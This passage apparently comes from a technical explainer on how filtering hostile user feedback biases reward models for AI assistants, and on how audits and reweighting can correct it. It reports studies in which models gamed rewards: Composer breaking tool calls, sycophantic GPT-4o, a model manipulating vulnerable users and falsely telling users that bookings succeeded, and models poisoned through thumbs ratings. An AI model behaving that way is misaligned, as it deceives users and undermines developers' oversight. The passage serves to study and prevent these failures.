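This is an inference from the arithmetic and from Cursor's experience. No public demonstration appears to exist, and there are reasons to expect a weaker effect than at Cursor. Composer could break a tool call at any time, and Cursor then discarded the example. An assistant can influence a user's anger only indirectly, and an angry user may still complain in civil language. Hostile messages are also rare, so the incentive would be noticeable only for failures that provoke far more anger than usual. Other rewards, such as a check that the program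 runs, could outweigh the incentive.

The filter also has to act on feedback about the model being trained, or on the data used to train its reward model. In the first case, each new version of the model can move towards answers that draw complaints the filter removes. In the second, the reward model learns to score enraging answers too highly, and reinforcement learning then makes those answers more common. A model trained once on another assistant's old conversations can't influence which complaints the filter removes, but it can still learn from the distorted data.

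A filter can have this effect without considering tone. Jin and colleagues drop pairs in which the existing reward model scores the rejected answer below −1, so the worst-scoring answers never serve as examples of what to avoid. If a developer applied this rule to a model's own answers over several rounds, training could penalize a terrible answer less than a mediocre one.

### When hearts are the only reward

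Han and colleagues went further than deleting some complaints. Their heart-emoji reward model ignored complaints altogether. They trained three assistants that differed only in how much weight this reward model had, and let real users try each one for at least a million requests:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
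| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The assistants earned more hearts partly by saying goodbye. Users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant with the highest weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both assistants trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that was not.

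According to the paper's summary, hearts can rise by up to 28% while helpfulness and safety hold steady. The detailed results support this better for the middle version, because the version with 28% more hearts lost the most helpfulness.

The usual accuracy tests would not have exposed the problem. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of real hearts, but Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. It did well when the test data had been selected in the same way as the training data, like a recommender tested only on songs that listeners chose.

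This experiment compares different weights on hearts, not hearts alone with hearts plus complaints, so it cannot show whether complaints about early goodbyes would have corrected the habit.

### How thumbs ratings mislead Meta's character chatbots

Nie and colleagues found several ways in which models that predict users' reactions go wrong:

- Users often skip the thumbs up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the models favour long answers over questions.
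- Users tend to click thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common, so the models favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the models can do well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer.
- The models give too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

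An uneven filter could worsen the third problem. If it deleted most complaints about romantic role-play but kept most complaints about images, the ratios would differ even if users were equally satisfied with both.

Nie and colleagues did not use the predictions as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of these biases and partly because the twelfth version of their model had failed. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored that version's answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but one trained on conversations with company testers did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The researchers attribute the failure to overfitting, in which the chatbot exploited quirks of one reward model, not to any filter. The disagreement between the two reward models was still a useful warning,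 and was visible only because the company had trained them on feedback from different sources.

The same project shows that collecting missing feedback can help. The chatbot often answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model favoured English answers to Hindi requests. Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and built training examples from failures in live conversations. Wrong-language answers fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. Nie and colleagues made both changes together, so the extra comparisons may account for only part of the drop.

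### The GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release in April 2025 because it made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

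OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The case illustrates what thumbs ratings can reward, but it does not isolate the effect of filtering. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and its assessment of the causes was early. OpenAI does not report whether it filtered the ratings, or compare a model trained on all the ratings with one trained on only some of them.

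Keeping every complaint might not have prevented the problem either. The new reward included thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says usually indicate that something went wrong. But a user who enjoys being flattered has no reason to click thumbs down, so the harm would produce few complaints.

The live test before release had the same weakness. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the users' ratings were good.

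## When is discarding hostile feedback the right choice?

The earlier calculations treated every angry rating as sincere, but some come from trolls. A reward model that learns from a troll's complaints will give good answers lower scores. If trolls wrote most of the hostile feedback, a developer would do better to discard it all than to keep it all, even though this would also remove some sincere complaints.

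### How many hostile complaints would have to be false?

Take answer type E again, the one that enrages people when it fails. It has 600 satisfied and 400 dissatisfied ratings. The filter drops 30 of the satisfied ratings and 280 of the dissatisfied ones because of their hostile wording. Suppose that s of those 280 complaints are insincere and should not count, and that all the other ratings are sincere. Then

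true share satisfied = 600 / (1,000 − s)

A developer who keeps every rating gets 600/1,000, or 60.0%, which is too low if any complaints are insincere. A developer who drops every hostile rating gets 570/690, or 82.6%, which is too high unless nearly all the hostile complaints are insincere. The two errors are the same size when the true share is halfway between these estimates, at 71.3%:

1,000 − s = 600 / 0.713 = 841, so s = 159

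Since 159 is 57% of 280, dropping all hostile ratings gives the smaller error only if more than about 57% of the hostile complaints are insincere.

| Hostile complaints that are insincere | True share satisfied | Error if all ratings are kept | Error if all hostile ratings are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 0 points | 22.6 points |
| 25% | 64.5% | 4.5 points | 18.1 points |
| 50% | 69.8% | 9.8 points | 12.8 points |
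| 75% | 75.9% | 15.9 points | 6.7 points |
| 100% | 83.3% | 23.3 points | 0.7 points |

The threshold depends on what the developer wants to get right. It rises to about 63% on the log-odds scale that reward models use. If only the order of E and M matters and all of M's ratings are sincere, it falls to 51%, because E is then truly the better type.

A developer can reasonably discard hostile feedback on most types of answer to save the trouble of checking it. Zeng and colleagues found that users are rarely hostile in response to these answers, and dropping so few ratings barely changes the satisfaction rate. E is different because the filter drops 31% of its ratings.

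### What the users of BlenderBot 3 did

Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, and its records give a rough idea of how much feedback from abusive users is false. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, had crowdworkers judge a sample of users' messages. They rated 31% of the messages as poor and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the sample. Users who had sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

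These figures describe users' conversation, not their feedback. Someone who insults a chatbot for fun may still click thumbs down only on bad answers, so Shuster and colleagues also compared users' clicks with crowdworkers' opinions of the same answers. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. The scoring rule favoured the dislikes, because it counted an answer as disliked if any one of three crowdworkers disliked it.

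In a follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) used a majority vote and separated abusive conversations from ordinary ones. They analysed 227,637 conversations and called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. About a quarter were adversarial. The table gives the share of the chatbot's messages that crowdworkers rated as good. Its last row combines the users' reasons for disliking a message, weighted by how common each reason was.

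| User's reaction to the message | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Like | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Dislike | 50% | 45% |

When users disliked a chatbot's message, crowdworkers disagreed with them slightly less often in adversarial conversations than in others, possibly because the chatbot wrote worse messages in adversarial conversations. But abusive users were somewhat less reliable when they reported messages as inappropriate. Crowdworkers found nothing wrong with 50% of the messages these users reported, compared with 44% in ordinary conversations. Xu and colleagues still conclude that much of the feedback from adversarial conversations is genuine.

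Even if every disputed dislike were insincere, the insincere share would be 45%, below the 57% that would justify dropping all of E's hostile ratings. The real share is probably much lower, since crowdworkers also disputed half of the dislikes in ordinary conversations, and most of those disputes are presumably honest disagreement. This is the closest published evidence on whether hostile users' complaints are false, but it is indirect because the safety classifier judged whole conversations, so an "adversarial" dislike did not necessarily come with hostile words.

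Abusive users' likes were less informative than their dislikes. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the messages that users liked, only about four points above the rate for messages that drew no reaction. A dislike lowered the approval rate by more than 30 points. A developer who wanted to discard some of these users' feedback would therefore lose less information by dropping their likes.

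Xu and colleagues also tested a filter that removed users whose feedback too often disagreed with a model's predictions. It raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on users' clicks from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on a smaller set of crowdworkers' ratings reached 88.8%, but crowdworkers had also labelled the test set, which gave that model an advantage.

The abusive conversations were also useful for training a safety classifier. The classifier used in BlenderBot 3 had an F1 score of only 51 out of 100 on the deployment data (F1 combines the share of unsafe messages a classifier finds with the share of flagged messages that are actually unsafe). After the researchers trained it on labelled examples from the same deployment, it scored 98. The old classifier was at a disadvantage, since it had already missed any unsafe reply that reached a user. Still, a developer who deletes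 abusive conversations outright loses this training material.

### A benchmark with synthetic trolls

The filter came from an earlier experiment that makes a stronger case for removing trolls. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained a small classifier to label messages as safe or unsafe. They divided 200 training examples with known correct labels among simulated users, giving each user about ten. Half of the users were sincere, and the other half were trolls whose labels the researchers corrupted.

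To find the trolls, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and had it predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until every example had a prediction. A per-message filter removed each example whose label disagreed with the prediction. A per-user filter removed everything from users with too many disagreements. A combined filter removed everything from the worst users, then removed the disputed examples from everyone else.

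The table shows the error rate of the final classifier. In the last column, the researchers used their knowledge of the trolls to remove them perfectly.

| Behaviour of the other half of the users | No filter | Single messages | Whole users | Combined | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, like the first half | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% |
| Flip 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
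| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| Submit only subtle abuse and mark it safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 5% |

The combined filter cut the error from 31% to 12% when trolls flipped labels, but raised it from 4% to 5% when there were no trolls. A developer who doesn't know which situation applies should therefore use the filter if the chance of facing such trolls is more than 5%, because the 19-point reduction with trolls is 19 times the one-point increase without them.

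The filter achieved this even though only 54% of the examples it removed in the label-flipping test were troll data. Losing a small amount of sincere data does little harm if the rest still covers the same kinds of message. But the benchmark had no groups of sincere users who disagreed with one another, so it could not show whose feedback the filter would remove in a real population.

Every filter failed against trolls who submitted only subtle abuse, without obvious swear words, and marked it safe. The combined filter raised the error from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues think this happened partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such abuse. A model that has only seen subtle abuse labelled "safe" has no basis for flagging the next such label as wrong. In preference data, the equivalent would be polite praise for an answer whose harm is hard to see.

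The experiment dates from 2022 and is tiny by current standards. Half of the users were trolls, probably far more than most services face, and the task was to recognise unsafe messages rather than rank answers. Ju and colleagues also tested the idea on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3. A method that considered a user's other messages was again better at finding poor ones than one that judged each message alone.

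### Why a user's whole record says more than one message

A single disagreement between a user and the model that checks their labels is weak evidence of trolling, because both sincere users and the model make mistakes. Suppose the model disagrees with 20% of a sincere user's labels and 70% of a troll's. A filter that judges each label separately would delete 20% of the sincere user's labels and keep 30% of the troll's.

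Now suppose each user has labelled ten messages, and the filter removes anyone with at least five disagreements. If the disagreements are independent, the filter has a 3% chance of removing a sincere user and a 95% chance of removing a troll. The rates differ this much because trolls give false labels repeatedly, and sincere users rarely make that many errors by chance.

Removing a user also deletes that user's correct labels. In Ju and colleagues' test, the label-flipping trolls left a fifth of their labels unflipped. Losing those labels helps explain why filtering whole users did worse than filtering single messages, and why combining the two filters worked best.

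The same accumulation puts a consistent minority at risk of removal. If a group of sincere users wants short answers when most people want long ones, and the model disagrees with 60% of their choices, the rule of five disagreements in ten would remove 83% of the group. A method based on disagreement can barely distinguish these users from trolls, and collecting more judgements from each of them makes their removal more certain. The annotator filters in *Balancing Quality and Variation* had this fault when applied to real people.

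The danger is smaller for factual questions, where a developer can discard wrong judgements, however sincere, without losing anyone's preferences.

### Trolls who lie consistently

A troll who nearly always gives the wrong label provides almost as much information as an honest user, because a developer can reverse the labels. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) tested this with simulated users who labelled real messages as safe or unsafe. Five users from a pool of 50 labelled each message. Trolls made up either half or 90% of the pool, and they either reversed the labels or chose them at random.

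Ilagan used latent class analysis, a statistical method that relies only on who agrees with whom, to sort the messages into two clusters and estimate how each user tends to label each cluster. When trolls reversed 95% of their labels, the method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy, even if trolls were 90% of the users and a majority vote would have produced the trolls' labels. When 90% of the users were trolls who labelled at random, the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote, since there was little consistent behaviour for it to use.

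The pattern of agreement shows two camps, but not which one is right. Ilagan settled this by assuming that most messages are safe, which makes the larger cluster the safe one. This assumption was true of the experiment's data and is plausible for a decent chatbot.

No similar assumption is available for matters of taste. Suppose 600 users prefer detailed answers and 400 prefer brief ones. A method that treats the minority as trolls and reverses their choices would count 1,000 votes for detail and none for brevity, while deleting their votes would leave 600 to none. Both results wrongly suggest that everyone prefers detail, but reversing the votes is worse because the larger count makes the developer more confident in that error.

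### Campaigns that need no rude words

People promoting a product have a stronger reason than trolls to submit false judgements. The best-studied target is Chatbot Arena, where a high rank brings a company publicity. Its rankings use the Bradley–Terry model, as many reward models do, so research on Chatbot Arena shows how sensitive Bradley–Terry scores are to a few deliberate votes.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated attacks on about 1.7 million historical votes and found that a few hundred dishonest new votes could raise a model's rank. In a Bradley–Terry ranking, each score depends on comparisons throughout the dataset, so even votes on other models can help the one an attacker wants to promote.

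The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), used a public set of about 100,000 votes. Moving a model up two or three places took fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes, or 2% of the total, and larger campaigns moved some models up by as many as 20 places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Manipulating a large service is therefore harder than manipulating a small one, but still feasible.

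In one strategy for these campaigns, participants judge every answer honestly but choose requests in an area where their favourite model does well. Checking whether votes are sincere cannot catch this, so Fleisig and colleagues propose giving each type of request a fixed weight in the ranking.

All these attacks were simulations. According to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Chatbot Arena knew of no real attempts at the time. The paper estimates that roughly a thousand votes could change the leaderboard if the site had no defences. It also describes defences the site had or was adding, such as logins, vote limits and bot detection.

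One proposed defence compares a user's votes with those of past users and flags anyone whose record would have less than a 1% chance of arising from ordinary voting. By design, it flags about 1% of honest users with typical tastes. Because it assumes that honest people have similar preferences, it would flag those with unusual tastes more often. For example, someone who writes only in Amharic might sincerely favour the one model that handles the language well. Attackers in the simulation could easily escape detection by imitating ordinary votes. Logins and vote limits make a campaign more expensive without judging anyone's opinions.

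Attackers can also target a model's training instead of its rank. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that a single ordinary user could lead a small language model to assert falsehoods or write insecure code, using only prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a routine test would not have revealed the attack.

In those experiments, malicious examples made up 10% of a training set of 2,000, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular assistant. But Hillel and colleagues point to evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, in which case a large service would not be safe just because of its size.

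A developer has good reason to discard manipulated feedback, but a hostility filter would not find it. Leaderboard votes have no tone, and a user who wants a model to repeat a falsehood has to reward the false answer. If other users swear when they object to the falsehood, the filter would delete their feedback and keep the attacker's.

### Praise for harmful answers

Feedback can also be sincere and still unsuitable for training. Developers sometimes disregard complaints about justified refusals, and for the same reason they should disregard thanks for instructions on stalking a former partner. The user's wishes should not determine the right response in these cases, so the developer is not trying to estimate them.

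A small amount of praise for harmful answers can do serious damage. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users gave high ratings to harmful answers, such as encouragement to return to drugs, and the model learned to give them such answers. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to identify them from the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no increase in either.

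Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users may not behave like real people, but the result requires only that a small minority reward harmful answers. If the model can identify that minority, good feedback from the other 98% does not correct what it learns about the 2%.

Removing the harmful examples worked only in part. When the researchers used language models to find problematic conversations and exclude them from training, harmful behaviour decreased in some settings, but in others the assistant learned subtler manipulation that the judging models did not catch. Training encouraged whatever the filter left unpunished, as it did with Composer's broken tool calls at Cursor.

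One of the simulated assistants tried to book hotels and restaurants through a tool that always failed. It learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, because users rated it before they could find out otherwise. A real customer would discover the lie on arrival and might then send a hostile complaint. That complaint could be the only feedback that contradicts the earlier praise, so a developer who filters out harmful praise has more reason to keep the complaint.

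### The people who have to read it

One reason to filter out hostile feedback is to protect staff. People read user feedback to label it, check it or investigate faults, and a steady stream of insults, threats and sexual messages can distress them. An employer should limit that exposure even if the messages contain useful information.

A developer can keep a hostile message away from staff without deleting the judgement from the training data. A thumbs down can count against an answer even if nobody reads the attached comment. A language model can also restate a complaint without the abuse, so that someone reviewing a complaint about an invoice program sees only that the program sorted the dates as text. The restatement may contain mistakes, and staff may need the original wording of threats against a named person.

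A developer who deletes every hostile message unread cannot know whether the insincere share is above or below the break-even point. Some reading is therefore hard to avoid, but a small sample can be enough. For type E, a developer could estimate the share to within about eight percentage points by reading a random 100 of the 280 hostile complaints, provided the readers can tell a troll from an angry customer.

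## How can developers measure and reduce the bias?

Developers can review a sample of discarded complaints to estimate how many are insincere and check whether the filter removes complaints about particular failures or from particular users.

### Auditing the discarded feedback

To audit the filter, developers first draw a random sample of discarded records. For each one, reviewers see the user's request, the answer and a neutral restatement of the complaint, and decide whether the complaint is justified. The restatement leaves out the insults, so they cannot sway the reviewers. In the invoice example, reviewers would read that the program sorted the dates as text and confirm this by running the code. They should record matters of taste, such as "too long", as preferences instead of judging whether they are justified.

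The sample should also include complaints that the filter kept, restated in the same way, so that reviewers don't know which ones it rejected. The developer also needs both kinds to calculate what share of justified and unjustified complaints the filter keeps. For answer type E, the filter kept 120 complaints and dropped 280. Suppose reviewers find that 90% of the kept complaints and 75% of the dropped ones are justified. The filter then kept 108 of 318 justified complaints (34%) and 12 of 82 unjustified ones (15%). It 'removed about two-thirds of the justified complaints, even though it kept them at a higher rate than unjustified ones.

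The developer can then compare keep rates by outcome, task and user group. The ranking may be biased if the ratio of satisfied users' keep rate to dissatisfied users' keep rate differs between, say, coding and medical answers. A language model could review the feedback more cheaply, but AI judges often miss valid corrections, so people should check at least part of its work.

Survey statisticians have used the same approach since 1946, when Hansen and Hurwitz proposed following up a random sample of people who had not returned a mailed questionnaire. Interviewers visited this sample, and each person they reached also represented others whom nobody visited. For type E, a developer could read every fifth discarded rating, or 62 of the 310. If 6 of those 62 are satisfied, they represent 30 satisfied ratings among the 310. Adding the 570 satisfied ratings that the filter kept gives 600 out of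 1,000, the true figure.

The method gives an unbiased estimate only if everyone in the follow-up sample responds. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys*, call this a strong assumption and consider it unrealistic today. This is less of a problem for developers, because they already have the discarded records on file.

Following up with people who don't respond can reveal bias in the early responses, as it did in the 2004 General Social Survey, a long-running American study. After about ten weeks, 2,171 people had not yet responded. Interviewers pursued a random half of them and gave double weight to each person they interviewed. *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey* (Smith, 2006) compared the people interviewed in the two phases. Those from the second phase were more likely to live in large cities, work full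 time, have a degree and be Democrats, but the phases did not differ significantly by gender or race. The early interviews alone would have understated support for the Democrats.

*A Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response* describes a mail survey in two states with about 53,000 respondents but response rates of 27% and 39%. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,300 nonrespondents, offered them money and a shorter questionnaire, and heard from more than 90%. Their answers made it possible to correct the original sample for nonresponse bias.

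*Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* points out that respondents' data alone cannot show whether nonrespondents' answers are missing at random.

#### How many records are enough?

For a simple random sample of n records, of which a share q are justified complaints, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(q × (1 − q) / n)

With 400 records, the margin is largest when q is 50%, at 1.96 × 0.025, or 4.9 percentage points. When q is 10%, the margin is 2.9 points. The margin is nearly the same whether the filter discarded ten thousand records or ten million, so a large service doesn't need a much larger audit.

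Comparisons between groups need more records. Splitting the 400 records equally among four tasks raises the worst-case margin of error to 9.8 points for each task. A group that wrote 5% of the discarded feedback would contribute about 20 records, with a margin of 22 points. The developer should therefore sample small groups more heavily, then reduce their weight when calculating overall figures.

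### Training with and without the filter

An audit shows only how the filter changes the data. To measure how much that change affects a reward model, a developer can train one reward model on filtered feedback and another on the same amount of unfiltered feedback.

In the example with answer types E and M, the filter leaves 1,625 of 2,000 ratings. The unfiltered training set should be a random 1,625 of the original 2,000, because a model trained on all 2,000 would have 23% more data and might do better for that reason alone. The developer should also repeat each training run several times, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

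The test set must include failures that enrage users, such as false claims of success or deleted files. Reviewers should choose the better answer in each test pair by examining the answers, without seeing how any user reacted. The developer should report results for these failures separately, because if they make up 1% of the test, a 30-point loss of accuracy on them would lower the overall score by only 0.3 points.

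A fair test also needs cases where the filter could help, such as justified refusals and topics that attract trolls. The developer should then train an assistant with each reward model, because an incentive like the one behind Composer's broken tool calls would appear only during that training.

Yeh and Li (2025) ran the closest thing to this comparison in *Clean First, Align Later*, although none of the filters they tested considers tone. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets, trained Llama3-8B directly on each cleaned version and on the originals, and scored the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model.

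The best method scored each pair with six public reward models and deleted the pair when more than half of them rated the answer the annotator rejected higher than the one the annotator chose. This raised the average score on all four datasets, for example from 6.00 to 7.29 on Anthropic-HH and from 6.51 to 6.83 on HelpSteer2. Most other methods were unreliable. Cleaning raised the average score in only 22 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset.

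Deleting suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs that the best method had flagged and found that many requests were vague or were only greetings. Reversing a label cannot fix a poor request, and some flagged labels were already correct.

These results support careful cleaning, but the scores may overstate the best method's benefit. Reward models were used both to select which pairs to delete and to score the outcome. If these models all score polished answers more highly, deleting the judgements of people who prefer plainer ones would raise the score even if users liked the answers less. Yeh and Li also used GPT-4o to compare answers, and human annotators largely agreed with its judgements on a sample of 50. They acknowledge that without known correct labels they could not measure how many valid judgements each method deleted. They did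 not equalise dataset sizes, so the best method's gains came despite having less data.

### Weighting the complaints that survive

A developer who still has the discarded feedback can put the sincere part back. Sometimes the text is gone, for instance because the company deletes abusive messages after a month and keeps only counts. Inverse propensity weighting can then correct the totals by weighting each retained record by one divided by its keep rate. If a group of N records has keep rate k, about N × k records remain, and weighting each by 1/k brings the total back to about N.

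| Type E ratings | Before filtering | Keep rate | Kept | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 600 | 0.95 | 570 | 1/0.95 = 1.05 | 600 |
| Dissatisfied | 400 | 0.30 | 120 | 1/0.30 = 3.33 | 400 |

The developer multiplies each record's term in the training loss by that record's weight. For comparisons, the weight depends on which answer lost. The filter kept 180 judgements against E, at a keep rate of 0.3, and 360 against M, at a keep rate of 0.9. Dividing each count by its keep rate gives 600 and 400, which restores the true 60% preference for M.

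#### When polite complaints are about something else

Weighting makes the 120 surviving complaints stand for all 400, which assumes that polite and hostile users object to the same things. Suppose instead that E has two faults, false claims of success and slow code, and that the false claims cause most of the anger:

| Complaints about type E | False claims | Slow code |
|---|---|---|
| Polite, kept | 40 | 80 |
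| Hostile, deleted | 230 | 50 |
| True total | 270 | 130 |
| Estimated total after weighting | 133 | 267 |

The weighted total is still 400, but two-thirds of the complaints now seem to be about slow code, when two-thirds were actually about false claims. A reward model trained with these weights would give E about the right score overall, but it would penalise slow code too much and false claims too little.

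Weighting fails completely for a fault that people only ever complain about in hostile terms, because every record must have some chance of surviving.

A developer can meet this requirement by letting a random tenth of hostile messages through the filter. About 28 of E's 280 hostile complaints would get through, each with a weight of 10, alongside the 120 polite ones, each with a weight of 1. The 28 would include complaints about both faults in roughly the same proportions as the full 280.

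Weighting increases random error because a few records carry most of the weight. A common measure of the effective sample size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 400² / (120 × 1² + 28 × 10²), or about 55, so the 148 weighted complaints are only as informative as 55 unweighted ones. A troll's complaint among the 28 would also count ten times.

#### Evidence from recommender systems

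Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, brought this method to recommender systems. In one demonstration, they filled in every missing rating in a film dataset, so that they knew the "true" ratings. They then revealed only 5% of them, mostly high ones. One flawed predictor gave five stars to some films that deserved one, and another gave five stars to the same number of films that deserved four:

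| Average error | One-star films rated as five | Four-star films rated as five |
|---|---|---|
| True | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Estimated from visible ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Estimated with weighting | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The visible ratings made the worse predictor look far better, because its mistakes concerned films whose ratings were mostly hidden.

Schnabel and colleagues also tested weighting on real ratings. On the Yahoo music data, it reduced the mean squared error for random songs from 1.89 to 0.99. They estimated the keep rates using 5% of the random ratings, which they left out of the test. For a second dataset, they asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error much less on this dataset, from 1.20 to 1.09.

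The source of the keep rates may explain part of the gap, though the two datasets also differ in many other ways. For the coats, the researchers estimated keep rates from features such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, without using any random ratings. Those estimates could not fully capture how a shopper's opinion of a coat might have affected whether they rated it. For hostile feedback, an audit serves the same purpose as the random ratings.

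The keep rates need not be exact. In simulations, Schnabel and colleagues found that even poor estimates gave better results than no weighting. If a developer believed that the filter kept 40% of E's complaints instead of 30%, the weighted total would be 300 complaints and satisfaction would come out at 67%, much closer to the true 60% than the unweighted 82.6%. Schnabel and colleagues also suggest that overestimating very small keep rates can be worthwhile because it limits the largest weights, though it adds some bias.

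### Adding a prediction to the weights

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing judgements. The developer predicts the outcome of every record, then uses the surviving records to correct the predictions:

estimated total = sum of all predictions + sum over kept records of (actual − predicted) / keep rate

Of the 310 hostile ratings of type E, 30 are satisfied. Suppose the filter keeps a random tenth, or 31 ratings, and 3 of these are satisfied. A poor model predicts that 20% of hostile ratings are satisfied, which gives an estimate of 62. For the 31 kept ratings it predicts 6.2, which is 3.2 too high. Dividing this error by the keep rate of 0.1 gives 32, and subtracting that from 62 gives a corrected estimate of 30.

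| | Correct keep rate (0.1) | Wrong keep rate (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction (9.7%) | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong prediction (20%) | 30 | 46 |

A doubly robust estimate has two parts and is unbiased if either one is accurate. In recommender systems, the parts are the keep rates and the predicted errors (*Debiased Collaborative Filtering with Kernel-Based Causal Balancing*, 2024). *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to preference training, but its two parts are a model of how likely the assistant was to write each answer and a model of people's preferences. It therefore protects against mistakes in either of those models but does not correct for deleted feedback.

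This method still needs some hostile feedback to survive the filter. If the filter deletes every hostile message, the correction has no records to work with, and the estimate depends on a model that infers angry users' views from polite users' feedback.

### Worst-case bounds

A developer who knows only how many ratings the filter removed can still set limits on the satisfaction rate for each type. For type E, satisfaction would be 57% if all 310 discarded ratings were complaints and 88% if they were all praise. For type M, which lost only 65 ratings, the limits are 66.5% and 73%. The ranges overlap, so the developer cannot tell from the counts alone which type people prefer.

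An audit of 62 of E's discarded ratings puts E's satisfaction at 60%, with a margin of about two points. The margin is small because only the 31% of ratings that the filter dropped are uncertain. Even the top of E's range is below the lowest possible figure for M, so the developer knows that M is better without reading any of M's discarded ratings. This assumes that every rating is sincere, and the developer would have to widen the limits to allow for trolls.

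Bounds can also guide training. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes an earlier method that lets the true chance of a rating appearing differ from its estimate by up to a set amount, then trains the model to do as well as possible in the worst case within that range. Developers have to choose the range, which may exclude the true value if it is too narrow. If it is too wide, training for the worst case can keep the model from learning much.

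### When users say nothing

An audit cannot recover feedback from people who never gave any. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for users who signal approval by copying an answer, tries to infer it from two unknowns: whether the user liked the answer, and whether they are disposed to react to it at all. Together these define four hidden groups, and only one of them produces a copy:

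| | Disposed to react | Not disposed to react |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | No copy |
| Dislikes the answer | No copy | No copy |

One small neural network estimates p, the probability that the user likes the answer, and another estimates t, the probability that the user is disposed to react. A copy places the record in the top-left group. Without a copy, the record could belong to any of the other three, and the method divides it among them:

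- likes it, not disposed to react: p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)
- dislikes it, disposed to react: (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)
- dislikes it, not disposed to react: (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose p is 0.8. An answer that nobody copied counts as 78% liked and 22% disliked in casual chat, where t might be 0.1, but as 29% liked and 71% disliked for a factual question, where t might be 0.9. Training uses these fractions as labels, updates both networks, recalculates the fractions and repeats. This procedure approximately maximises the likelihood of the observed copies.

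Wang and colleagues prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. This condition is hard to meet because the chance that a user copies an answer is p × t, where p is the chance that the user likes it and t is the chance that a user who likes it copies it, and developers can't work out p and t from the copies alone. A copy rate of 8% could mean that 80% of users like the answer and 10% of those copy it, or that 10% like it and 80% of those copy it.

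The method still did well in the researchers' simulation. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
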